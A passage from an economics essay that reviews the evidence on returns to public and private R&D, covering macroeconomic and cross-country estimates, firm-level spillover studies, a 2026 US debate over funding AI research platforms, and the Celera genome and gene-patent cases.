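By "broadly align", Fieldhouse and Mertens mean that all these figures can be right at once. Since 1947 companies have paid for 54.1% of American R&D, nondefence government budgets for 20.3% and defence budgets for 25.6%. If d is the return on defence research, then

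0.541 × 55% + 0.203 × 171% + 0.256 × d = 67%

which gives a d of about 10%. That is low but believable. It is a weak test, though, because d can absorb almost any mismatch. If the nondefence return were 210%, d would have to be about −22%, and Fieldhouse and Mertens doubt that defence research makes the economy less productive. They call these back-of-the-envelope calculations and point out that the shares have changed a great deal over the years.

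The figure for company research is 55%, compared with about 81% for all public research and 171% for public research outside defence. Jones and Summers' 20% figure is not comparable with these because it includes a realistic delay before benefits arrive, and the others don't account for that delay.

Benefits per dollar are even harder to compare because they depend on assumptions about how long the gain lasts and what discount rate to use. Jones and Summers get $13.30 per dollar by assuming the gain lasts forever and discounting it at 5% a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens get only $7.43 from a much higher yearly return, 171%, because they assume the gain fades by 16% a year and discount it at 7%. On the second set of assumptions, a return of 67% is worth about $2.90.

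If public research outside defence does return about three times as much as company research, the reason may be that more of it is basic research. About 34 cents of each federal nondefence R&D dollar goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each company R&D dollar. Fieldhouse told Science|Business that it may not matter much whether OpenAI or the NSF pays for basic research. None of these studies compares public and company money spent on the same type of research, so they can't show whether he is right.

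### Patents that the public paid for

Gazzani and colleagues count patents instead of dollars, which gets them closer to separating who pays for research from who owns the result. They sorted more than 7 million American patents into three groups. Private organisations paid for and owned about 97%. The government paid for another 2% that private organisations owned, including many university patents. The government both paid for and owned the last 1%.

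For each quarter from 1950 to 2015, the study estimated how many patents of each kind to expect, given earlier patenting, output, productivity, share prices, interest rates and research spending. It then tracked what followed an unexpected surge. When a surge in publicly funded but privately owned patents raised the total number of patents by 1%, productivity rose by about 0.2%, peaking after eight or nine years. After an equally large surge in wholly private patents, productivity rose by no more than 0.1%. Publicly owned patents had no significant effect on average, although very large gains followed the most disruptive of them, particularly in health and biotechnology.

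Surges in publicly funded, privately owned patents accounted for about 20% of the medium-term swings in productivity, which is remarkable for a group that makes up 2% of patents. Because this is a share of the swings, it doesn't mean that these patents produced a fifth of all growth. The surge in the comparison is also rather artificial, because the group has to grow by about half to raise the total number of patents by 1%.

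Publicly funded patents also cost far more, partly because much public research isn't meant to produce patents. Research spending comes to about $25.1 million per publicly funded patent and $0.82 million per private one. After allowing for cost, Gazzani and colleagues estimate that a public dollar added $8.86 to GDP and a private dollar $4.72. The margins of error overlap even at the fairly loose 68% level, ranging from $4.60 to $13 for public money and from $1.20 to $8.20 for private.

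Gazzani and colleagues describe their main results as conditional correlations, which don't prove causation. A scientific breakthrough could lead to more public patents and also raise productivity in other ways, even if the patents themselves contributed little. The patents may also reflect other things that grants pay for, such as trained scientists. And if the government had not funded an invention, someone else might have.

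They tried to rule out reverse causation by using only the part of public patenting that could be predicted from the budget changes identified by Fieldhouse and Mertens. The results barely changed, which makes reverse causation less likely. But the check relies on the same judgement that those budget changes were unrelated to future productivity, so it is not independent confirmation.

These results also don't establish that private ownership makes public research more productive. NASA and the defence and energy departments kept a larger share of the patents they funded, while the NIH and NSF mostly left them with universities and other grantees. Comparing patents by owner therefore partly compares different fields of research, such as spacecraft and medicine. Among publicly funded, privately owned patents, those funded by the NIH and NSF had the strongest link to later productivity, and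 those funded by the Department of Defense had a weaker but still significant link.

### Weaker results in other countries

Comparisons between countries have been much less favorable to public research. In a 2001 working paper for the OECD, Andrea Bassanini and colleagues compared 15 countries from 1971 to 1998. They found a positive coefficient for private R&D (0.26) and a negative one for public R&D (−0.37). The OECD's 2003 study of the sources of economic growth drew on this work and also attributed the link between research and growth to business R&D rather than to research done elsewhere. Taken at face value, these findings support Kealey's argument.

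Bassanini and colleagues suggested that public research might crowd out private research, but they also thought their method might miss the benefits of basic research, which arrive slowly and indirectly. Other economists got different results. In 2004, Dominique Guellec and Bruno van Pottelsberghe found that in 16 countries, a 1% larger stock of public R&D was associated with 0.17% higher productivity in the long run, compared with 0.13% for private R&D. Two years later, Mosahid Khan and Kul Luintel couldn't reproduce this with newer data and a slightly different set of countries, but they did find a positive effect once they added variables such as public infrastructure and foreign investment.

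Van Elk, ter Weel and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the Returns to Public R&D Investments*, ran several of these models on one larger dataset covering 22 countries from 1963 to 2011. The simplest models mostly gave results statistically indistinguishable from zero. More flexible models mostly gave negative results, with 1% more public R&D associated with up to 0.29% less output. When they added trade, public capital and foreign investment, most results became positive but small, with 1% more public R&D associated with up to 0.07% more output. They concluded that public research does not automatically raise growth and that its effect seems to depend on the country, and they cautioned against reading their estimates as causal.

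These results are not directly comparable with the American ones because "public" has a different meaning here. Van Elk and colleagues counted research done in universities and government laboratories, whoever paid for it, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens counted research that government paid for, including work by NASA's contractors. The country panels also have no equivalent of the 257 budget changes, so if a government raised research spending because growth was slowing, the research could look harmful. Inconclusive results like these are weak evidence that public research fails, but they count against assuming that the American return applies everywhere.

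Britain's official estimates are positive but lower. The UK government's *Science and innovation* (2014) put the return at 20 to 50 pence a year for every pound of public money. Frontier Economics' *Returns to Public R&D* (2024), which the government commissioned, compared 40 industries from 1998 to 2019 to see whether those that draw more on public research became more productive after that research expanded. The consultants estimated a return of up to 40% after six years, against about 20% in earlier work. They attribute the difference largely to revised economic data, and warn that their estimates may be too high if they left out something that raised both research and productivity.

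*The value of public R&D* (2025), from Britain's science ministry, DSIT, converts this into a net benefit of £8 for every public pound spent outside defence. At the government's usual discount rate of 3.5%, a gain of 40 pence a year that starts after six years and then fades by 5% a year is worth a little under £4. Much of the rest comes from company research, since DSIT assumes that each public pound eventually attracts £2 of private R&D. The £8 is close to the $7.43 and $8.86 from the United States, but the agreement is less reassuring than it seems because the three calculations use different lags, discount rates and rates of fading. DSIT also manages most of the British government's research money, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

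British estimates do not show the large advantage for public research found in the United States. DSIT estimates that company research returns 20% a year to the company and at least another 20% to everyone else. The total, at least 40% a year, is about the same as the return on public research. Public research may still be worth more over time, because economists usually assume that its benefits fade more slowly, and because Frontier Economics did not count the company research that public research encourages.

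### Long waits, few cases and foreign discoveries

Part of the disagreement comes from how long research takes to raise productivity. One study that Jones and Summers cite found a lag of about 20 years between academic research and productivity in the industries that use it. Frontier Economics looked no more than 10 years ahead, and Fieldhouse and Mertens no more than 15. If the benefits of basic research mostly arrive later than that, these studies understate them. But over a longer period, more unrelated events can affect productivity, which makes the effect of research harder to isolate.

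These studies also have fewer independent cases than the number of data points suggests. Fieldhouse and Mertens have 74 years of quarterly data, or 296 quarters, but that covers only about five separate 15-year periods. Van Elk and colleagues list a British study of national productivity with only 17 observations. It found a positive link between productivity and research council funding, but none for public R&D as a whole. With so little data, a reasonable change in method can change the result.

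Knowledge also crosses borders. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues) estimates that the United States captures only about half of the productivity benefits of its nondefence public research. The full social return should include the other half, although an American government that cares only about Americans should ignore it. Foreign benefits could also explain why country comparisons find so little, since a country that spends nothing can learn from one that spends a lot. That explanation works less well for the OECD panels, because the paper finds most of the foreign gains outside the OECD.

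### The 2026 dispute over AI platforms

In 2026 American officials and scientists are arguing over whether to move federal research money from universities to AI-driven platforms. The main platform belongs to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. Under the mission, the Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data so that AI systems can propose hypotheses and help run experiments. The administration has also sought large cuts elsewhere, and Science|Business reported a proposed 35% cut in federal research spending, which Congress seemed likely to soften.

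The White House argues that AI can get more discoveries out of each public dollar, that the country needs to stay ahead of its rivals, and that the existing system is giving worse and worse value. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in 2025 that biomedical research budgets had soared since the 1990s without a matching rise in new drugs, and complained about the paperwork that takes up scientists' time.

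Critics reply that universities train the scientists who would use these platforms and produce much of the data that the AI systems learn from. They also doubt that faster computing can make up for having fewer laboratories to test its predictions. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) warn that cutting nondefence research could hurt growth more than past rounds of deficit reduction did, because the research cuts in those rounds were mostly to defence. They also cite a study of 22 American universities, in which researchers whose fields lost federal money published less and started fewer high-tech companies.

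The whole-economy studies don't settle this argument, because an AI platform at a national laboratory is public research too. The 171% is an average for nondefence research in universities, government laboratories and companies, and it doesn't show the return for each. Gazzani and colleagues found that universities and research institutes had the strongest links to productivity per patent, which favours the critics. But their data end in 2015, and those of Fieldhouse and Mertens end in 2021, so neither study measures the return on AI-driven research.

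Kratsios's complaint about declining value has some support. Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge evidence that research productivity has fallen in recent decades, which makes past returns a less reliable guide to future ones. But the economists who found the decline suggested that one cause may be the relative fall in public spending on fundamental research. If so, cutting university science further would worsen the decline.

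The studies are more informative about moving money into defence, which the White House's fiscal 2027 request would do. There may be good military reasons for the shift, but the American evidence gives no reason to expect the same economic return. In the postwar data, the effect of a change in research funding on productivity became clear only after eight to 15 years, so the results of decisions made in 2026 may not show up in the productivity figures until the mid-2030s or later.

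## Studies of firms exposed to public and private research

Economists have only one American economic history to study, but they can compare thousands of companies, some of which work much closer than others to a given piece of research. When NASA's budget rises, a maker of electronic components may learn something useful from the work NASA pays for, while a brewer probably won't. Comparing the two over the same years reduces the effect of wars and recessions that hit both. But economists first have to work out which companies the research could have helped.

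### How to measure a spillover

The usual measure of how much one organisation might learn from another, which goes back to a 1986 paper by Adam Jaffe, is the overlap between their patents. Patent offices sort inventions into hundreds of technology classes. If T_ik is the share of company i's patents in class k, then

closeness(i, j) = Σ_k T_ik T_jk / (√(Σ_k T_ik²) × √(Σ_k T_jk²))

The result is 1 if the two companies patent in the same classes in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no classes.

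Suppose half of company A's patents are in batteries and half are in electric motors, while all of company B's are in batteries. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the bottom is √0.5 × 1 = 0.71, so their closeness is 0.71. If B has built up $200 million of R&D, it adds about $141 million to the pool of outside research that A might learn from. A drug company with no patents in either class adds nothing to the pool. Economists test whether A becomes more productive when its pool grows, after allowing for A's own research.

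This measure is crude because it treats any two classes as unrelated, even if engineers often move between them, and it misses companies that keep their inventions secret.

### What company research is worth to other companies

A company's research can help firms that use the same technology and hurt firms that sell the same products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects by using patents to measure how similar companies' technologies were and sales by industry to measure how much their markets overlapped. For example, makers of car batteries and hearing-aid batteries share technology but not customers, whereas makers of battery buses compete with makers of hydrogen buses despite having much less technology in common.

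A boom in batteries could raise every battery company's research and sales together, which would look like a spillover. Bloom and colleagues therefore relied on changes in tax credits. If California raises its research tax credit, companies with laboratories there will do more research for reasons unrelated to how well a similar company in Ohio is doing.

A study of 705 listed American companies found that the social return on company research was at least twice the private return. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 companies, and found similar results.

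| Study | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 20.7% | 55.0% |
| Lucking and colleagues | 13.6% | 57.7% |

The newer figures come from a short calculation. At the median, a company's yearly sales were 2.345 times its accumulated stock of R&D. A 1% larger stock raised the company's own sales by 0.015%, and a 1% larger pool of research by its technological neighbours raised them by 0.231%. The social return combines the two:

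2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

The private return leaves out the neighbours' gains but includes business taken from rivals. When rivals did 1% more research, a company's market value fell by 0.086%. Lucking and colleagues assumed that half of this fall came from lost output and half from lower prices, which gives

2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6%

About three quarters of the private return therefore comes from taking business from competitors. This business stealing is common, as the theory of patent races suggests, but spillovers are much larger. Business stealing was strongest in pharmaceuticals, perhaps because companies develop near-copies of each other's drugs.

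The calculation treats all companies as equally large and equally connected to others, although Bloom and colleagues found that smaller companies' research has a lower social return because these companies work in technological niches. Lucking and colleagues also conclude that each $1 of R&D brings $4 of social benefit, but they calculated something different, that the social return is about four times the private return.

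Companies seem to respond to this gap. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer reported in 2021 that companies do more research when their own inventions draw on it and publish less when close rivals use it. Society often benefits from rivals' use of research, so companies may be cutting back on some of the work with the largest spillovers.

This evidence supports the view that companies do too little research, but it doesn't show whether a government should respond with tax credits or university grants.

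### Companies close to government research

Dyèvre (2023), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, used the same measure of closeness for public research. He matched listed American companies to their patents from 1950 to 2020 and identified the patents that federal money had at least partly funded, whoever did the work.

Publicly funded patents rely more on science than privately funded ones. About 22% of their citations go to scientific papers, compared with 6% for privately funded patents, after adjusting for technology, the inventors' past productivity and their estimated wages. Patents in a wider range of technologies also cite publicly funded patents. The difference in reliance on science appears both among companies' patents and among universities' patents, so the type of employer doesn't fully explain it. It could still come from the type of research the government chooses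 to fund.

Dyèvre used changes in 17 federal agencies' research budgets to test whether public research made other companies more productive. Wars, the space race, the 1973 oil shock and terrorist attacks moved these budgets for reasons that had little to do with any one company's prospects. For each company, he measured how closely its patents matched each agency's and converted the results into shares that add up to 100%. If NASA's share is 25%, a 1% rise in NASA-funded patents raises the company's exposure to public research by 0.25%. He allowed five years for funding to produce patents and another five for the patents to affect companies.

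The Pentagon also buys more during a war, so a company whose technologies are close to the Pentagon's might do well because of those orders alone. Dyèvre therefore left out the industries most likely to sell to the government, including aircraft, missiles and drugs. He also checked whether the more exposed companies had already been growing faster, and in the main version of his analysis they had not.

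A 1% rise in exposure, which is measured in patents, raised a company's productivity by about 0.025% after five years, and the gain lasted at least ten years. In Dyèvre's data, 1% more funding raised exposure by about 0.55%, which implies a productivity gain of about 0.014%.

When he kept only 47 budget changes with clear political causes, the effect of a 1% rise in exposure grew to 0.071%. He thinks the difference probably reflects which agencies remained. The Department of Defense accounts for 15 of the 47. This is a little surprising because Fieldhouse and Mertens could not find a reliable return on defence research.

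Smaller companies gained more. A company with 62,500 employees gained about a quarter less than one with 23,000. But all the companies studied are listed, with a median of 5,000 employees, so the smaller ones are not necessarily small businesses. *Heterogeneous Effects of Public R&D Spillovers and Structural Change*, a working paper with a similar design that covers the same years, finds instead that larger and older companies benefit most. It also finds a much bigger effect in manufacturing than in services. Because the two studies conflict, it is hard to know which companies gain most from public research.

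### Are public spillovers larger than private ones?

Government budgets can't be used to measure how private research affects other companies, so for that comparison Dyèvre used differences in how lenient patent examiners are. Each specialised unit of the patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random. An agency or company that happens to get lenient examiners ends up with more patents from the same research. Dyèvre compared companies whose technological neighbours had lenient examiners with companies whose neighbours had stricter ones.

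The invention exists whether or not the examiner grants the patent, so this test measures the effect of granting more patents, which may differ from the effect of doing more research. Dyèvre suggests that a grant makes an invention more visible and signals its quality. A patent also lets its owner stop others from using the invention, which could reduce the spillover.

In Dyèvre's preferred version of the analysis, a 1% rise in exposure to publicly funded patents raised productivity by 0.084%, and the same rise for private patents raised it by 0.042%. Other versions gave a lower figure for private patents, and he concludes that spillovers from public research are two to three times as powerful as those from private research.

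The private estimate is too imprecise to support that ratio. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.41% to 0.49%, so private spillovers could be harmful, zero or several times larger than public ones. Dyèvre calls the evidence on the difference "mixed" in the body of the paper, but Science|Business reported without that caveat that public spillovers were three times as large. The ratio also compares equal percentages rather than equal amounts of money. Companies spend much more on research than the government does, so if the ratio were right, the public advantage per dollar would be even larger.

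The estimate for public research also changed a lot between drafts. In January 2024 Dyèvre reported that a 1% fall in public spillovers lowered productivity growth by 0.17%. By June the figure was 0.03% to 0.08%. Most of the change seems to come from how he measured productivity. In January he used value added per worker, which rises when a company gives its workers more machinery. In June he used total factor productivity, which excludes that effect. A 2024 conference poster by Dyèvre appears to show estimates of about 0.20% for value added per worker and less than 0.05% for total factor productivity.

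He describes the evidence better in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Essays in innovation and growth* (2024, put online in January 2026), where he writes that public spillovers "appear to be larger" than private ones, without giving a ratio.

Dyèvre also built a model of the whole economy, in which the decline of public R&D explains about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since 1950. The model relies on his spillover estimates, including the imprecise one for private research. I would treat the result as an illustration, because it was about a third in both drafts even though the main estimate for public research fell so much between them.

 

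Like Fieldhouse, Dyèvre suspects that any advantage of public R&D comes mainly from the research being basic rather than from who pays for it. "It's not necessarily that the state is better at funding R&D," he told Science|Business.

### Does public money replace company research?

Most of the firm-level evidence suggests that public funding increases private research, whereas Kealey expected it to displace at least as much as it paid for. In Dyèvre's data, companies with 1% more exposure to public research spent about 0.03% more on their own R&D five years later. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviewed about 20 years of studies of subsidies and tax credits and found that both tend to raise private R&D spending, but that their effects on patenting and productivity are less certain.

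Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied defence research using data on industries across OECD countries and on individual firms. They also found that companies spent more on their own R&D in industries where governments spent more. According to Clancy, they estimate that a lasting 1% increase in an industry's defence R&D goes with 0.08% more productivity growth in the long run. Civilian research could explain some of that, because countries often raise their defence and civilian research budgets together.

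Studies of particular grant programmes show more clearly who benefits. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied National Institutes of Health grants, using quirks in the funding rules that gave some research areas more money than others. Dyèvre reports that they found 1.4 extra patents in the targeted medical area and 2.2 in other areas for every additional $10 million. Counting only patents related to the disease Congress meant to target would therefore miss most of the extra patents.

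Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan (2022) studied Department of Energy grants to companies. Some states automatically add their own money to these federal grants, so similar companies can receive different amounts. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) reports that for every patent the grant winners produced, others produced three more. The government paid for this work and companies did it, so large spillovers don't require a university.

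The French government put billions of euros into clusters of academic laboratories. In *From Public Labs to Private Firms*, Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues measured how close each company's work was to the science in those clusters. The most exposed quarter of companies raised their R&D effort by 20% compared with the least exposed quarter. This is good evidence that public funding crowds in private research, because the money went to academics and the companies paid for the extra research themselves. But neither more R&D spending nor more patents is a social benefit in itself.

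### When universities compete with companies

Arora and colleagues found a less favourable pattern among established American companies. They followed listed companies that did R&D and held patents between 1980 and 2015, and separated three university outputs: published papers, people with PhDs, and patented inventions.

The researchers estimated how many scientific papers, PhD theses and university inventions were relevant to each company. They matched papers through the scientific fields in which the company had published, theses through the similarity of their text to the company's patents, and inventions through patent classes. To avoid mistaking a technological boom for an effect of university science, they used only the changes in federal research budgets that they could predict from the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees in charge.

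The table shows what followed an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies. The last column counts scientists prominent enough to appear in a national directory.

| What increased | Company patents | Company papers | Prominent scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| University papers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Relevant PhD theses | +53% | +22% | +9% |
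| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |

Companies' profits rose as the supply of PhDs grew and fell as university inventions increased. Arora and colleagues think profits fell mainly because of competition from startups that commercialise those inventions. A company facing such a startup earns less from its own inventions, so it has less reason to do the research behind them. Companies at the technological frontier lost less from university inventions and gained more from PhDs.

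The usual argument for public science, made by Nelson and Arrow, treats knowledge as something anyone can use once it is public. Arora and colleagues challenge this with their finding that established companies respond to university science mainly when it comes as a trained person, whom only one company can employ at a time, or as an invention that somebody can own. They concluded that expanding public science may not bring the lasting productivity growth that standard theories predict.

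The result for papers is somewhat uncertain because scientific fields are broad. A company may care about only a few papers in its field, and counting the rest could hide the effect of those few. Papers did encourage company research somewhat in the life sciences, which fits the results on medical grants. Arora and colleagues warn against assuming that other industries work the same way.

A fall in company research is also not necessarily a loss to society. A company adds little by reinventing something a university has already invented. If a startup wins customers with a better product, those customers gain while the established company's profits fall. The study covers only listed companies, so it includes established firms' losses but not most of the startups' gains.

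### Do the two sets of findings conflict?

Dyèvre found that public research makes companies more productive, while Arora and colleagues found that some public research leads companies to do less research of their own. Both studies use listed American companies, though Dyèvre left out drug makers, so differences between the samples can't explain much of the difference in findings.

The studies measure different outcomes. A company that licenses a university's invention instead of developing its own could become more productive while patenting less. But Arora and colleagues found that profits fell, which fits competition better than cheap access to new technology.

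The findings on patents conflict. In Dyèvre's main results, 1% more exposure to public research raised a company's own patenting by about 0.02%, while Arora and colleagues found that company patenting fell sharply after university patents increased. Dyèvre's result is fragile, though. When he used only the 47 budget changes with clear political causes, the estimated effect became negative and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

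The period each study covers probably matters too. The companies in Dyèvre's study were most exposed to NASA and defence research from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, before the Bayh-Dole Act encouraged universities to patent. Arora and colleagues' study starts in 1980, and university patents grew about twenty-five-fold between 1981 and 2016. A NASA-funded patent in 1965 was probably less likely than a university patent in 2005 to end up in a startup that competed with an established company.

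Dyèvre also did not separate the effect of new PhD graduates from the effect of patents. When an agency funds more research in a field, the field usually gains both, so some of the productivity gain he attributes to patents may come from companies hiring those graduates. If so, the two studies partly agree.

Neither study shows that published papers alone make established companies more productive. Dyèvre measured exposure through patents, and Arora and colleagues found little response to papers. A government that stopped paying for the research behind the papers could still lose benefits, because doctoral students learn by doing that research and university inventions often grow out of it.

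## The same discovery made in a company and in a university

Companies and universities choose different research questions, so differences in their average output can reflect the questions as well as who did the research. If later inventors build more on university patents than on company patents, universities may be better at inventing, or they may just work on more basic problems. To separate these explanations, economists have looked for cases where a company and a university made the same discovery.

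An earlier study without such matching shows why it helps. Trajtenberg, Henderson and Jaffe (1997), in *University Versus Corporate Patents*, compared the two kinds of patent partly by looking at the later patents that cited them. One of their measures, generality, captures how widely those citations spread across technologies:

generality = 1 − Σ_k s_k²

where s_k is the share of citations that come from technology class k. A patent with all its citations from one class scores 0, and one with citations split equally among four classes scores 0.75. University patents tended to do better on generality and on a measure of importance. But Trajtenberg and colleagues assumed from the start that universities do more basic research, and used that assumption to check that their measures captured how basic an invention was. Their results can't show which institution would have done more with the same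 question.

Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1995) had already found, in *Universities as a Source of Commercial Technology*, that the universities' lead in citations also disappeared in the mid-1980s. Citation rates fell for universities in general, and smaller institutions, whose patents attracted fewer citations, obtained a growing share of university patents. This doesn't necessarily mean that university research got worse, because a university that starts patenting its minor inventions as well as its major ones will lower its average citation rate.

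### Finding the same discovery twice

When two teams reach the same result within a few months of each other, both may publish it, and later scientists often cite the two papers side by side to credit both teams. In *Made in Academia* (2018), the management scholar Michaël Bikard used this habit to find what he calls "paper twins". He searched the references of 42,106 articles in 15 leading journals for pairs of papers that came out at most a calendar year apart and had no author in common. He kept a pair only if more than half of the articles citing either paper cited both, and always cited them together.

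This left 720 pairs, of which 49 matched a company paper with an academic one. Some papers belonged to more than one pair, so the final sample was 39 discoveries reported in 90 papers. For one of these discoveries, Millennium Pharmaceuticals and Rockefeller University both traced the obesity of a strain of diabetic mice to a mutation in the receptor for the hormone leptin. X-Ceptor, a San Diego company, later patented a treatment for obesity and other diseases, citing Millennium's paper but not Rockefeller's.

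The twin papers seem to be close matches. They appeared 2.2 months apart on average, and journals printed 24 of the 39 sets back to back. Bikard also hired ten postdoctoral researchers to compare the papers without knowing who had written them. The only statistically significant difference was that the academic papers were more detailed.

### Why inventors cite the company's paper

Bikard looked at 479 patents that cited at least one of the twins. In about 43% of cases the inventors cited all the papers reporting the discovery. When they cited only one, they chose the company's paper about twice as often as the academic one. So the chance of a citation was roughly

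Company paper: 43% + (2/3 × 57%) = 81%

Academic paper: 43% + (1/3 × 57%) = 62%

which makes the academic paper about 23% less likely to get one. This is after adjusting for other differences between the papers. The raw rates were 74% and 62%, a gap of about 16%.

In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (2013), Bikard concluded from these discoveries that firms "amplify the technological impact" of new science. A company might do this by developing a finding further, or by passing on know-how that makes it easier to use. In the 2018 article he argues instead that inventors pay less attention to academic work, because they treat a company's name on a paper as a sign that the finding is reliable and commercially useful.

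The tests in the article fit the second explanation better. Bikard left out patents from the organisations that had produced the papers, so a company's work on its own discovery can't explain the gap. The gap remained when he excluded inventors who had ever published with the scientists behind the papers, and when he dropped discoveries whose lead scientists held both a company and a university post. It also appeared for papers from the ten most prestigious universities. Even academic inventors favoured the company's paper, although the evidence for them is weaker. The gap seemed to shrink over time, which makes sense if inventors rely on a paper's origin mainly while a finding is new and uncertain. With only 39 discoveries, though, comparisons between subgroups are rough.

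The inventors Bikard interviewed were sceptical of universities. A scientist at a biotechnology firm told him that promising data from a competitor would carry a lot of weight, but the same data from an academic laboratory would not, because companies often fail to reproduce academic results. Bikard did not test whether this distrust is deserved in general, but it is harder to justify for the twin papers, since a company had reported the same finding.

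It isn't clear that anyone lost much from the neglect of these papers. Every patent in the sample cited at least one twin, so the inventors knew about the discovery. American patent rules don't require them to cite two papers that disclose the same thing, and one inventor compared citing papers to "checking the box". The loss would be more serious for academic findings that no company has duplicated, because an inventor who misses the paper misses the discovery. Bikard's method can't measure how often that happens.

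### Academic work far from industry

Companies also pay more attention to some universities than to others. In *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, Bikard and Marx compared papers reporting the same discovery from different universities to see whether location affects this attention. They defined a hub as a place where inventors within 50 miles produced more than 5% of the patents in a relevant technology over five years.

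In August 1998, the journal Cell published two papers on how a protein called BID carries the signal for a cell to die. One came from Harvard Medical School in Boston, close to a hub for the relevant technologies, and the other from a medical school in Dallas, far from any. Patents cited the Boston paper more often. Across 146 discoveries, company patents were about 10% less likely to cite a paper from outside a hub than a paper reporting the same discovery from inside one, even after allowing for the distance between the inventor and the university. The disadvantage was smaller for prestigious universities and for those with formal ties to industry.

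Being near a hub made a clear difference only if the hub was in the right specialty, not just in biotechnology generally. This suggests that companies hear about academic work from people in their own field.

A later version of the study, *Bridging Academia and Industry* (Bikard and Marx, 2019), adds data on about 10 million academic articles. It finds that academic research in hubs is also of higher quality and more applied. A simple comparison of Boston with Dallas would therefore exaggerate the effect of location. Still, a government that pays for excellent science in a region without related companies may have to do more to get industry to notice it.

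### Two efforts to sequence the human genome

A company and a public project did the same work on a much larger scale when they sequenced the human genome, that is, worked out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. The public effort, the Human Genome Project, began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to do the job in three years. The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003 and promised a draft before then. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, but the public project continued until April 2003, and by then it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

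Under a 1996 agreement in Bermuda, the public laboratories posted their data online within 24 hours. Celera let academics use its data free for non-commercial research, but nobody could pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the same genes would be free within about two years.

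Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, measured how these restrictions affected later research. She compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first, about 6% of the total, with other genes sequenced in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of genes | 1,682 | 2,851 |
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
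| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The table overstates the harm, because some public laboratories had targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. When Williams allowed for how much scientists had already written about each gene, the gap in papers fell from 0.88 per gene to 0.33, and the gap in diagnostic tests fell from 2.4 percentage points to 1.4.

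She then compared research on each Celera gene before and after the gene became public. Once the restrictions ended, scientists published about 0.11 more papers a year on each gene, a large increase given that the average for all genes was 0.24.

Her third test compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict when it became public, so the timing was close to random. New papers on the later group soon appeared at the same rate as those on the earlier group, but scientists still knew less about the later genes years afterwards. They seem to have lost about a year of research to the extra year of restrictions and not made up for it since. Overall, Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

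The restrictions had this large effect even though academics could use the data for free. Williams spoke to one scientist who was unsure whether she was even allowed to share it with her own graduate students. Companies that wanted a licence for a new test had to describe their idea to Celera, which developed tests itself and could have copied it. This illustrates Arrow's point that information is hard to sell.

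Williams also cites a study of genetically engineered mice on which DuPont held rights. When DuPont's restrictions ended, citations to papers on the mice rose by 20 to 40% compared with papers on other mice. The restrictions had also made the experiments less diverse, as Aghion and colleagues' theory predicts.

Science may still have been better off with Celera than without it. The 20 to 30% loss is relative to a world in which Celera sequenced the genes in 2001 and gave them away. Without Celera, researchers would have waited for those genes until at least 2002 or 2003, and perhaps longer, since many observers credit the competition with speeding up the public project. Some scientists may also have switched from Celera's genes to others, in which case the loss to research as a whole was smaller. Williams suggests that a government could have paid Celera to release the data, which would have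 rewarded the company and kept the genes open to everyone.

### Why gene patents did less harm

If contracts held back research on Celera's genes, patents on genes might have done the same. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found no sign of a large effect. They studied 15,524 genes that appeared in American patent applications filed from late November 2000 onwards. Applicants won patents on 4,858 of them.

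The two groups attracted similar amounts of research and similar numbers of clinical trials both before and after 2001. For papers and trials, Sampat and Williams could rule out a difference of more than 2% in either direction. The result for diagnostic tests is less certain. About 12% of the genes were used in a test. Patented genes were 0.9 percentage points less likely to be used in one, but the margin of error allows for a fall of up to 17%. A second method, based on how lenient each patent examiner was, also pointed to small effects but was much less precise.

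Scientists were more interested in the patented genes even before anyone patented them, so simply comparing those genes with all others would have been badly misleading. Companies used 13.6% of patented genes in tests and 6.2% of the others, a gap that could be mistaken for evidence that patents encourage product development.

Patents and Celera's contracts both required companies to get a licence, but only Celera's contracts kept genes out of the open databases that researchers used, because they banned passing on the data. A patent application had to state the gene's sequence, which went into those databases whether or not the patent office granted the patent, so anyone could look up both groups of genes that Sampat and Williams compared. Sampat and Williams think this difference explains why only Celera's restrictions did much damage. I find that plausible, though neither study tests it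 directly. It is also possible that many products never needed a licence, because courts ruled on few gene patents and nobody knew how broad they were.

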